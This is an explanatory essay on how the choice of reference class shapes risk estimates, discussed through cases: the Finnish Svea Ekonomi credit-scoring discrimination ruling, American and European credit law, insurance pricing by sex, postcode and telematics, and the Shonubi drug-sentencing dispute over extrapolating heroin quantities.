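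Even repeated observations may not show whether defendants' risks of missing court are fixed or change with each result. If missed court dates worked like the draws from Dawid's urn, all defendants would start with a 50% risk that rose after each missed date and fell after each one they kept. Their records would be statistically identical to those of people whose fixed risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The difference would matter to a judge at a first hearing. If the risks are fixed, the defendant may already be very likely or very unlikely to come back. If they develop as in the urn, everyone at a first hearing has the same risk, and helping a defendant keep the first court date would also make later absences less likely.

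## Lending: refused on the record of people like you

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi refused him. He had no payment defaults in the lender's records or in the national credit data file. Svea didn't ask about his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it didn't have to justify the refusal. It then explained that it had relied on a statistical score, which might differ considerably from his own profile.

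Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against Svea on 21 March 2018. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the ombudsman called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and said other creditors were using similar scores.

The system scored applicants on four traits: sex, first language, age and place of residence. For each one, it gave fewer points if bad credit records were more common among people who shared the applicant's trait. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) report in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman, a native speaker of Swedish, or at least 51 years old.

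Svea gave his place of residence the lowest possible score because too few people lived there for the data to give a statistically significant rate. It treated a lack of evidence as evidence of high risk. Shrinkage would instead have pulled the estimate for his area towards the rate for a larger region.

The tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited Svea from continuing the practice. It gave the company six months to comply and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if Svea disobeyed, according to the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset. Svea's country manager objected that no outside body should define a lender's criteria. The company said it would appeal but never did.

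In the tribunal's view, assessing creditworthiness means looking at "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets", and a lender may not decide solely by assuming that the applicant will behave as other people have. Read literally, this would rule out nearly all credit scoring, because even a model that uses income relies on how past borrowers with similar incomes behaved. The ruling makes more sense as a restriction on which traits may define the class. Income and debts affect whether somebody can afford the repayments, while a first language has no direct bearing on that.

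### Whose outcomes a score uses

A typical credit score starts from past loans with known outcomes. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial regulator, defines bad credits as those more than 90 days overdue and recognised as impaired, plus some that the lender terminated earlier. A loan that is 89 days late and still running counts as good. A scorecard is a statistical model that compares a new applicant with past borrowers of both kinds.

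Svea's system used a different class and a different outcome. It counted bad credit records from any kind of debt in the population, so its groups included people who had never borrowed from Svea and some who had never borrowed at all. The published accounts of the case don't show how closely the share of Finnish men with such a record corresponds to the share of male customers who fail to pay for building materials.

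Lenders that use their own loan records also never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a problem similar to the one with detained defendants. Suppose a bank has lent to people under 25 only when a parent guaranteed the loan. Its young borrowers will have an excellent record, and a model that ignores guarantees will rate young people as safe. The opposite error can last longer. If a bank wrongly believes that people from a certain area are bad risks and refuses them all, it will never collect the repayments that would correct the mistake.

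Credit analysts use *reject inference* to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. One method assumes that they would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with similar records. That assumption fails if loan officers refused applicants for reasons that the records leave out. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repaid, but those loans have different terms.

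A more reliable method is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. Suppose the young nurse's lender, which breaks even at a default rate of 8%, lends to 200 such people and 24 default. The lender loses $10,000 and estimates their default rate at 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%, so the refusals were probably justified. If only 10 had defaulted, the lender would have made $7,500 and found a group of profitable customers it had been turning away.

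### Thin files

A thin file is a credit record with little personal history. The Finnish applicant's file was thin for Svea's purposes. A register that lists only defaults is equally blank for someone who has repaid ten loans and someone who has never borrowed.

An example shows why the choice of class matters most for such people. Two applicants belong to groups with default rates of 12% and 5%, and the lender's threshold is 8%. With no other information, the lender refuses the first applicant and approves the second. It then learns that both have a clean three-year repayment history. In each group, 70% of the people who will repay have such a history, compared with 20% of those who will default, so by Bayes' theorem the estimated default risks fall to about 4% and 1.5%. The lender now approves both, and its choice of group no longer affects the decision.

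Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that widely used American credit scores were about 5% less predictive for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less predictive for people in the bottom fifth of incomes than for those with higher incomes. Most of the difference came from the limited information in these borrowers' credit files, so fitting the scoring model better to each group would have done little to remove it. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

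Noise doesn't hurt everybody in a group. When a lender knows little about individuals, its estimates of their risk cluster around the group's average. If that average is above the threshold, the lender refuses reliable borrowers along with the others. If it is below, some people get loans that the lender would have refused them if it had a more detailed record. Women with thin files may have benefited from Svea's system in this way.

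### Which classes the law permits

The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, makes an exception for age. A lender may use age in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system doesn't count age against anyone aged 62 or over. The system must be based on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must revalidate it from time to time. Svea's figures for the general population might not have met that standard.

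The regulation's official commentary also lets a lender choose classes by age, with one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, each using the traits that predict best in that group. So federal law would allow a lender with a sound system to refuse the young nurse because of how other borrowers under 25 had behaved, but not to refuse a man because of how other men had behaved, even if the statistics were equally good.

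The table compares the tribunal's view of Svea's four traits with American federal credit law.

| Trait | Finnish tribunal | ECOA and Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| First language | Not allowed, because it divides applicants along ethnic lines | Not on the list, but may stand in for national origin |
| Age | Not allowed here, though it may be legitimate when assessing young people | Allowed in a sound scoring system that doesn't penalise people of 62 or over |
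| Place of residence | Not allowed without proof of a link to the individual's ability to repay | Not on the list, but may stand in for race |

Language and residence can be proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about forbidden or unmeasured ones. If most people in a district belong to one ethnic group, a score based on the district can treat that group worse even if the data doesn't include ethnicity. MTV Uutiset reported that Finland's ombudsman has given a similar warning about places of residence.

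Until 2026, Regulation B left room for disparate-impact claims against such a score. Under that doctrine, a lender can be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the lender's intentions, unless the rule serves a legitimate business need that a less harmful rule could not reasonably meet. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to end such claims under the regulation, and it issued its final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule removes the reference to an "effects test" and states that ECOA doesn't authorise disparate-impact liability, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. It took effect on 21 July. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

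Deliberately using a postcode as a substitute for race remains unlawful. But a machine learning model can find the same pattern without anyone intending it, and the CFPB reads ECOA as giving the applicant no claim in that case. Mortgages are partly an exception, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

The new reading may not last. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit against the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*), but California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts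 fair-lending enforcement*).

British law is stricter than American law in some respects. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that direct discrimination needs no hostile motive and that a good reason doesn't excuse it. Direct discrimination also includes using an exact proxy, such as a state pension age that differs between men and women. Yet financial firms may use age to price risk, and a lender could lawfully refuse people because they own an Android phone, since neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected trait. So the classes a lender may use are not simply the most relevant ones.

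Sargeant and Magnusson propose a way to separate real differences between groups from a model's mistakes. They define the error for an individual as

error = estimated risk − true risk.

Their standard, *conditional estimation parity*, requires the average error to be the same in each protected group among people with the same legitimate traits, such as income and debts. They conclude that Svea's system failed because it ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently when other variables were equal. But the estimates could differ and the average errors still be equal if Finnish speakers really did default more often. Svea could have tested this by comparing predicted and actual defaults among its customers in each language group. The tribunal's objection to using language would stand whatever the comparison showed.

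### When producing a score is a decision

Lenders often buy scores from another company, so it can be unclear who is responsible for the reference class. In the Finnish case, AlgorithmWatch says an outside provider supplied the score, while Sargeant and Magnusson describe the scoring system as Svea's own.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an arrangement in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weights it assigned to the data as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

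Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The Court held that calculating a probability of repayment is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have rights against the bank, which usually didn't know how the score worked, but not against the bureau, which knew how it worked.

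The judgment fits cases where a bank refuses everybody below a certain score, because whoever chose the traits and the comparison group has then largely determined the outcome. But the Court didn't say which traits a bureau may use. Article 22 also allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, subject to safeguards. And a bank whose staff seriously weigh other evidence may fall outside the ruling.

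Svea itself came under Article 22 in a separate case about an upper age limit for credit. The European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that Finland's data protection authority classed the company's online service as automated decision-making. The authority also found the age limit unacceptable, because age alone doesn't show whether somebody can pay. In the earlier case, the applicant would have got his loan if he had been older.

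### The lenders' case for group data

Lenders have a serious argument for using group data. People have no borrowing record until they have borrowed, so a bank that considers only personal history would shut out young adults and recent immigrants. Group rates give the bank some basis for a first loan. They are also quick and cheap to use, which matters for a small online purchase where the customer expects an answer in seconds.

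Banning lenders from using a trait can reduce access to credit as well as increase it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 8% and has equal numbers of male and female applicants with no credit history. If 10% of the men and 4% of the women would default, a lender that may not use sex estimates everyone's risk at 7% and approves them all, so the men get loans they would otherwise have been refused. If the rates are 12% and 6%, the shared estimate is 9%, and the lender refuses everyone, including the women it would have approved without the ban.

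This argument does little to defend Svea's treatment of the Finnish applicant. Group data is easiest to justify when better information doesn't exist, but Svea used it to refuse him without asking about his income, debts and job, which the tribunal named as proper grounds for a decision. His answers might also have led to a refusal, but it would have been based on his own finances.

Cost is a weaker excuse now than it was in 2015, because Finland has since opened a Positive Credit Register where lenders can look up applicants' income and existing loans. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that every lender it examined used the register and took account of income, though some ignored outstanding debt. It also found that, eight years after the Svea decision, some lenders had not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied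 with equality law. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, Finland's consumer credit rules have also covered most interest-free credit since 20 November 2026, so they apply to more online purchases.

Lenders can also cite low default rates as evidence that a model works, but these rates don't show whether borrowers have taken on too much debt. A borrower may repay a loan by falling behind on the rent. Sweden's financial regulator penalised Svea Bank and Resurs Bank for deficient credit assessments, and a lower court annulled the penalties the following year. An appeal court then restored the penalty against Resurs Bank. Lindahl's *The Administrative Court of Appeal upholds a decision on penalty fees* explains that the bank lacked information about matters such as children in the household and certain other loans. The court saw no reason to consider the bank's loan losses, because the law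 exists to protect consumers from taking on too much debt.

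## Insurance: sex, postcode and the price of a policy

A car insurer accepts most applicants and uses its risk estimate to set a price, whereas a lender mostly uses one to decide whether to lend. Even a small change in reference class therefore alters what somebody pays for insurance. The insurer also has less need to be right about individuals, because it has to collect enough from all its customers to pay all their claims, and many ways of dividing them into classes achieve that.

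### Two ways to divide the same drivers

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers who together make 100 claims a year, each costing £5,000. Leaving aside expenses and profit, it needs £500,000 a year in premiums. It could divide the drivers by age or by where they live.

| Division | Class | Drivers | Claims | Premium | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By age | Under 25 | 200 | 36 | £900 | £180,000 |
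| | 25 and over | 800 | 64 | £400 | £320,000 |
| By area | City | 500 | 70 | £700 | £350,000 |
| | Village | 500 | 30 | £300 | £150,000 |

Both ways of dividing policyholders bring in exactly £500,000, but a 22-year-old who lives in a village pays £900 under one and £300 under the other. When each member pays the average cost of their class, premiums always equal total claims, so the insurer has no accounting reason to prefer either division.

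Actuaries call a premium *actuarially fair* if it equals the expected cost of the customer's claims. That cost depends on the class used to estimate it, so £900 and £300 are both actuarially fair prices for the young villager. The director of AA Insurance told The Independent that basing car premiums on risk is "by definition fair", but actuarial fairness determines a price only once somebody has chosen the classes.

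A better argument for fine classes comes from competition. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer's profitable customers leave and its expensive ones stay. Suppose the same drivers fall into the following groups.

| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 drivers, 26 claims, average cost £1,300 | 100 drivers, 10 claims, average cost £500 |
| 25 and over | 400 drivers, 44 claims, average cost £550 | 400 drivers, 20 claims, average cost £250 |

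One insurer now prices by age, a rival prices by area, and every driver takes the cheaper quote. Only the older city drivers choose the insurer that prices by age, and they pay £160,000 and claim £220,000. Everyone else chooses the rival, paying £220,000 and claiming £280,000. Each insurer loses £60,000, although either would have broken even if every driver had been required to buy from it. An insurer that priced each of the four combinations of age and area separately would break even on whoever signed up, so its competitors would have to divide their customers just as finely.

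This argument loses much of its force when customers can't leave, or when the law stops every insurer from using the same trait.

### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

In the 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department took 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart*, decided on 25 April 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

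Nobody disputed the statistics, but Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the Act's wording, which forbids discrimination against "any individual". Many women die younger than the average man, and those women had taken home less pay for years and would get nothing in return.

The department replied that without the extra charge, men would subsidise women. Stevens answered that better risks always subsidise poorer ones in group insurance. Unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones, and heavy smokers may subsidise the pensions of people with healthier habits. Actuaries could also have found differences by race, since a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, but the Act plainly ruled out charging by race.

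Chief Justice Burger's dissent makes the strong reply that an employer can test whether a particular woman can do heavy work, but nobody can test how long she will live. Using reliable statistics about women therefore treats them, in Burger's words, "as individually as it is possible to do". A common rate for men and women is also a group average. A woman who dies at 66 still gets a poor return, because she has paid for colleagues who live to 90. The ruling replaced a narrower class with a broader one, which is hard to describe as treating people as individuals.

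Two American actuarial bodies had sent the Court a brief, which The Actuary's *The Manhart Case* (1978) summarises. They took no side on the case but warned that a sweeping decision could disrupt pensions for millions of people. They argued that members should pay in proportion to the risk they bring to the pool, both to prevent adverse selection and to be fair between individuals.

Anderson (1978), an actuary, disputed the brief in *A Critique of the Manhart Brief*. Women's death rates were about 63% of men's among people with standard insurance, but some medical conditions raised death rates to around five times the standard. Social class seemed to matter at least as much as sex. Pension plans ignored both medical conditions and social class. Even according to the brief, social policy might rule out classification by race. Anderson concluded that choosing criteria is a matter of professional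 judgement, and that actuaries had no compelling reason to keep sex after leaving out health and smoking.

That answer seems right for a workplace pension. The department couldn't claim to match contributions to risk when it used one risk factor and ignored larger ones. Adverse selection wasn't a threat, because employees could leave the plan only by leaving the job. The Court also noted that the department had reported no such problem since equalising contributions in 1975.

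The Court left the open market largely alone. An employer could still give each retiree an equal sum to buy an annuity, which pays an income for life, and Burger pointed out that the companies selling annuities were free to keep using separate tables for men and women. The Court later narrowed this exception in *Arizona v. Norris*, reprinted in Education Week's *The Court's Decision* (1983), by ruling against employers' plans that paid women smaller pension benefits.

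### The European ban

A European directive of 2004 required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states exempt types of insurance where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and on 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared it invalid from 21 December 2012 (*Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*).

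The Council of the European Union had defended the exemption by arguing that men and women are not in comparable situations, because insurers sort risks into statistical categories and the level of risk may differ between the sexes. The Court answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive made equal prices the rule, which presupposed that men and women were comparable, and an exemption with no time limit worked against that rule. This reasoning is narrow because it rests on an inconsistency within the directive. It leaves open whether pricing by sex would be unlawful if legislators had never adopted the rule.

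Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, accepted in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010) that insurers may assess groups, since exact forecasts for individuals are difficult or impossible. But she called sex a "substitute criterion" for things that affect risk more directly, such as work, diet, drinking and drug use. Although these are harder to record and verify, she thought convenience didn't justify using a trait people can't change.

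The difficulty is that insurers use substitutes everywhere. Age stands in for experience and caution, and postcode for traffic and theft. Kokott treated age differently from sex because age changes naturally, so a young driver can expect to grow out of the higher price. Insurance Age's *Insurance industry dismayed by ECJ ruling* reports a different objection from the Association of British Insurers, that taking sex into account gives both men and women a more accurate price. This is true on average if sex still predicts claims after the insurer has used everything else it knows. But the same could be true of race, and Kokott regarded race-based premiums as plainly unacceptable.

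Insurers could evidently set prices without using sex, at least for car insurance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) list eight member states, including Belgium and the Netherlands, where national law already excluded sex-based prices for car insurance.

### What happened to premiums

In Britain, an analysis by the comparison site MoneySupermarket less than a month after the ban began found that premiums for women aged 17 to 19 had gone up by an average of £231 (Canadian Underwriter, *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing*, 2013). The rise was much smaller in a year of data from another comparison site, GoCompare. Its study of seven million quotes between November 2012 and November 2013, cited by Newcastle University (2016), found that premiums for men and women had fallen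 by £146 overall and had risen only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9.

Neither figure measures the effect of the ban alone, because car insurance was getting cheaper for other reasons at the time. A £9 rise while prices were generally falling could mean that young women would have paid considerably less without the ban.

A common price can also be expected to be higher than the average of the two old ones. Suppose men cost £900 a year to insure and women £500. With equal numbers, the insurer breaks even at £700. If some women then buy less cover or go elsewhere, and men become 60% of the customers, it has to charge £740 to break even. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) reports that data from seven EU countries, two of which had already banned sex-based car premiums, support this prediction. Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner, in *Possible Market Implications of Unisex Insurance Pricing*,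 expect larger effects for annuities and life insurance, which people can choose not to buy. Car insurance is compulsory, so the concern there is that drivers with artificially cheap cover will take more risks.

### Jobs as a proxy for sex

Simon Douglas of AA Insurance said that the ban had led insurers to reassess how they used age, occupation, postcode and car model, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance*. A model can change the weight it gives these factors without anyone intending it. Suppose again that men cost £900 and women £500, and that occupation has no effect of its own. If 90% of plumbers are men and 90% of dental nurses are women, then in an insurer's data with sex deleted, plumbers cost £860 on average and dental nurses £540. A female plumber who used to pay £500 now pays £860 because most plumbers are men.

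The economist Stephen McDonald looked for this pattern in British quotes from before and after the ban. He found signs of it among young drivers, whose premiums rose in male-dominated occupations relative to female-dominated ones.

The Commission's guidelines allow factors correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". For example, insurers may charge more for a powerful engine, even if more men drive such cars, but not for a driver's height or weight. Occupation is harder to judge because it can be both a proxy for sex and a real risk factor, since some jobs involve more driving or driving at riskier hours.

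In *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016) describe a way to separate the effect of sex from the effects of other variables. Using a car insurer's data, they compared the industry's usual method of leaving sex out of the formula with a benchmark in which the other variables couldn't act as proxies for sex. They found that proxy effects were likely for young and old drivers. In the example of the plumber and the dental nurse, an insurer could apply the benchmark by estimating the effect of occupation with sex in the model, then charging everyone the average of the male and female prices, so both women would pay £700. This requires the insurer to keep sex in its data, which the Commission's guidelines permit as long as individual prices don't depend on it.

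### Postcodes and ethnicity

British insurers don't collect data on ethnicity, but they do use postcodes. In 2022, the charity Citizens Advice obtained 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes, and reported that people paid at least £280 more where over half the residents were people of colour. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* compares two neighbouring parts of Sandwell, near Birmingham. A 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta would pay an average of £1,975 in Princes End and £2,796 in Great Bridge, which has a larger ethnic minority population but similar official scores for crime and road accidents.

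The Association of British Insurers answers that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if everything else is the same. This rules out direct discrimination but doesn't explain why the teacher should pay £821 more in Great Bridge.

The most detailed study is *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in December 2025. It used 6.1 million policies and census data for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. It adjusted for the insurer's forecast of claims on each policy, the customer's age group, whether the area was urban, and details of the policy. In the table, the unexplained difference is the gap between the average premium and the premium the model predicts for similar policies in a hypothetical all-white area.

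| Place | Residents from ethnic minorities | Average premium | Unexplained difference | Difference as a share of the premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | 1.1% |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | 2.4% |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | 3.5% |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | 3.1% |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | 4.5% |

Without the adjustments, the difference for Luton would have been almost £300. Reynolds, the FCA's interim director of insurance, concludes in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that differences in risk overwhelmingly explain the differences in price. Reynolds suggests the rest may come from motoring convictions, overheads, or an extra charge where insurers are less certain of the risk.

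The study mainly tests whether premiums follow the insurers' forecasts. If an insurer overestimated claims in Luton, the study would treat the resulting overcharge as explained. Barakov and colleagues wanted to repeat the analysis with actual claims, but 53% of the values were zero or missing. In simpler comparisons, average actual claims also rise with an area's minority population, and the forecasts exceed them by a roughly constant amount in most areas. When the researchers left out the zeros, actual claims rose even faster with minority population than the forecasts did. So insurers probably aren't inventing the higher cost of areas with larger minority populations, although the claims data are too incomplete to rule out errors in particular places.

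Age makes a larger unexplained difference. After the same adjustments, drivers aged 31 to 65 paid about £130 less than those aged 17 to 24, nearly five times the gap in Luton. Insurers may lawfully vary prices by age if they can show that the variation reflects risk, but their own forecasts of claims don't fully account for this gap.

Even a perfectly accurate postcode rate doesn't settle whether an insurer should use the rate for a street, a district or the whole of Luton. A smaller area is more specific to the driver, but its rate is harder to estimate precisely. Whichever area the insurer chooses, a careful driver pays for local claims. Some of those claims result from dangers the driver shares, such as theft and heavy traffic, and others from how the neighbours drive.

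### Drivers who accept monitoring

Telematics could reduce insurers' reliance on such classes. A phone app or a device in the car records mileage, speed, braking and the time of each journey, and a model estimates how often people who drive that way make claims. The reference class changes from "people under 25" to something like "people who drive 6,000 miles a year, rarely at night, and seldom brake hard". The new class is narrower and depends more on what the driver does, but the estimate still comes from other people's claims.

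The gains for safe drivers come from people who used to share a price with them. Suppose the 200 drivers under 25, who all pay £900, fall into four groups of 50 that cost the insurer £300, £700, £1,100 and £1,500 per driver. The insurer offers drivers who accept monitoring a price equal to their own group's cost, and charges everyone else the average cost of the unmonitored drivers. The safest group accepts, which raises the average for the rest to £1,100. The next group then accepts, and the average rises to £1,300. The third group then accepts too, leaving the most expensive drivers to pay £1,500. Total premiums haven't changed, but the safest drivers pay £600 less and the riskiest pay £600 more.

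This disadvantages safe drivers who value privacy. If 10 of the safest 50 refuse monitoring on principle, the insurer puts them in the class "people who declined" with the 50 riskiest drivers and charges them £1,300 each. The insurer has no data showing that these 10 drive badly. Their premium is high because the riskiest drivers raise the average cost of the class.

Real markets haven't necessarily gone that far. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a voluntary monitoring scheme at a large American insurer. Safer drivers were more likely to join, as the example assumes. But many drivers were reluctant to be monitored, so the insurer had to offer large discounts and couldn't profitably raise prices for those who declined. Drivers also became about 30% safer while they were monitored. This is an advantage over pricing by sex or postcode, since drivers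 can change how they brake more easily than they can change their sex or address.

In *Fairness in Uncertainty* (2020), a critique of actuarial fairness, Sylvestre Frezal and Laurence Barry reject the idea that telematics is a step towards charging each driver for their own risk. In their view, there is no individual risk for the premium to match, because the probability belongs to the class that the insurer has constructed. Several of the philosophers discussed earlier would agree. If Frezal and Barry are right, an insurer can't justify a finer division by saying that it brings the premium closer to what a customer truly owes.

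But their objection does not undermine the argument from adverse selection. The insurers that priced by age and by area lost money because their customers could choose between them, whether or not any driver had a true risk. An insurer can therefore have a sound commercial reason to use narrow classes even if it cannot claim that they are fairer.

### Rules for insurers' algorithms

A 2021 Colorado law, one of the most specific on the subject, covers insurers' use of algorithms, predictive models and outside data such as credit scores, locations and occupations. It prohibits a practice that is correlated with race, sex or another protected trait if the practice produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a group defined by that trait, and if that outcome exceeds what the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, can reasonably account for. The state's rules on how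 companies must govern and document such models applied to life insurers from 2023 and were extended to private car and health insurers in October 2025.

Most of the £300 difference in Luton would probably pass this kind of test, because expected claims account for it, and the dispute would be about the remaining £28. The result would depend on whether the regulator accepted the insurers' forecasts or required data on actual losses.

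Britain has no equivalent statute for insurance algorithms, although the FCA requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes. According to Financial Institutions News, a government taskforce suggested that the FCA could limit the risk factors insurers use or make them publish their pricing models, but doubted that this would reduce premiums. Banning a factor mainly changes who pays, because insurers still have to cover the claims. In a letter published by Beyond the Vote (2026), Citizens Advice accepted that risk largely explained the price differences the FCA had found, but was disappointed that nobody had followed this up with help for people facing higher costs. It also feared that AI and more personalised pricing could widen the differences.

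Regulators who want to test prices by race also need data that insurers don't have. In 2023, Colorado drafted a rule under which life insurers would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address. An insurer would be using direct inference to assign people to racial groups, and wrong assignments could hide a real difference in how it treats those groups.

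## A sentencing fight over the class: United States v. Shonubi

In *United States v. Shonubi*, a drug case of the 1990s, prosecutors, defence lawyers and several statisticians argued in open court over the choice of reference class, which lenders and insurers usually make in private. Four and a half years of the defendant's prison sentence depended on the outcome.

### Eight trips and one seizure

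On 10 December 1991, a customs inspector at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York became suspicious of Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Lagos via Amsterdam. An X-ray showed foreign bodies in his digestive tract, and over two days he passed 103 balloons of heroin. According to the appeal opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), a chemist picked four balloons at random, weighed the heroin in them and multiplied the average by 103, which gave 427.4 grams. A jury convicted Shonubi of importing heroin and of possessing it with intent to distribute.

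The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips since September 1990. Federal sentencing guidelines required the judge to count the heroin from those trips as if the jury had convicted Shonubi of importing it, but nobody had seized or weighed any of it. A first offender faced 78 to 97 months in prison for a total of 400 to 700 grams, and 151 to 188 months for 3 to 10 kilograms.

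In 1992 Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, the number of Shonubi's trips, and sentenced him to 151 months. This estimate used a very narrow class, Shonubi's own trips, but the weight was known for only one of them. The appeals court agreed in 1993 that all eight were smuggling trips but rejected the multiplication. It wanted "specific evidence" of the amounts, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

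### The 117 couriers

For the second sentencing, the prosecution used a broader class, the 117 Nigerians in its records whom officers had caught at the same airport with swallowed heroin during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. Their average load was 432.1 grams. The government's expert, David Boyum, had a computer pick seven of the 117 loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. He calculated a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on his first seven trips. Adding the load from the eighth trip raises that threshold to 3,140 grams.

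Weinstein also appointed a panel of experts. One of them, David Schum, divided a pound of powdered sugar among 103 balloons, thought about what it would be like to swallow them, and concluded that couriers must learn to carry more over time. The panel therefore assumed that Shonubi had started with the smallest load among the 117 and worked up to 427.4 grams. Weinstein added his own model, which multiplied a low estimate of each load by the probability that the trip had involved heroin.

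| Method | Total for eight trips | Offence level before adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419 g | 34 |
| Random draws from the 117 couriers, plus last load | Over 3,140 g (75% probability) | 34 |
| Weinstein's model | 2,110 g | 32 |
| Learning curve, equal increases | 1,930 g | 32 |
| Learning curve, slower increases | 1,479 g | 32 |
| Last load only | 427 g | 28 |

In 1995 Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams, which meant level 32. The appeals court had also ordered him to add two levels because Shonubi had lied at his trial, so the sentence came to 151 months again.

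Boyum's simulation treated seven trips by one man like trips by seven different men, a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. If Shonubi always carried light loads, all seven would have been light, but the random draws mixed light loads with heavy ones. The simulation therefore probably made the total look more certain than it was.

The 117 couriers also differed from Shonubi on his earlier trips in that they had all been caught. Suppose half of all couriers carry 200 grams and half carry 500, and inspectors catch 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. The average load is then 400 grams among couriers who are caught and 346 among those who get through. Multiplying each average by seven trips and adding Shonubi's last load gives 3,227 grams with the first average and 2,849 with the second, which is below the 3-kilogram line. Weinstein had asked his fellow judges whether couriers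 with more heroin were likelier to be caught, but their opinions couldn't replace data on couriers who got through.

### What the appeal court wanted

In January 1997 the appeals court rejected the sentence again. Newman wrote that the court had required evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and the 117 records were about other people. The evidence could be circumstantial. For example, a judge could have used accounts of Shonubi's drug deals if he had kept any.

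Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was itself an extrapolation, from four balloons to 103. Newman replied that Shonubi hadn't contested the figure, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that it came from his own balloons. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, had also noted that the chemist chose the four balloons at random, while Shonubi's last trip wasn't a random pick from his eight and so might differ from the others in ways that affected the load.

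The court ordered a sentence based on the last load alone, and Shonubi got 97 months. In effect, the court counted no heroin for seven trips that it had accepted were smuggling trips, which is far too low as an estimate. The panel's figure of 1,930 grams implies that the lightest of the 117 loads was about 55 grams. Even with only that much on each earlier trip, Shonubi's total would have been about 813 grams, above the 700-gram limit for level 28. The ruling makes sense only as a rule about which side should lose when the government can't prove an amount. Newman justified the rule by the unusual severity of guidelines that punished unproven conduct as heavily as proven conduct.

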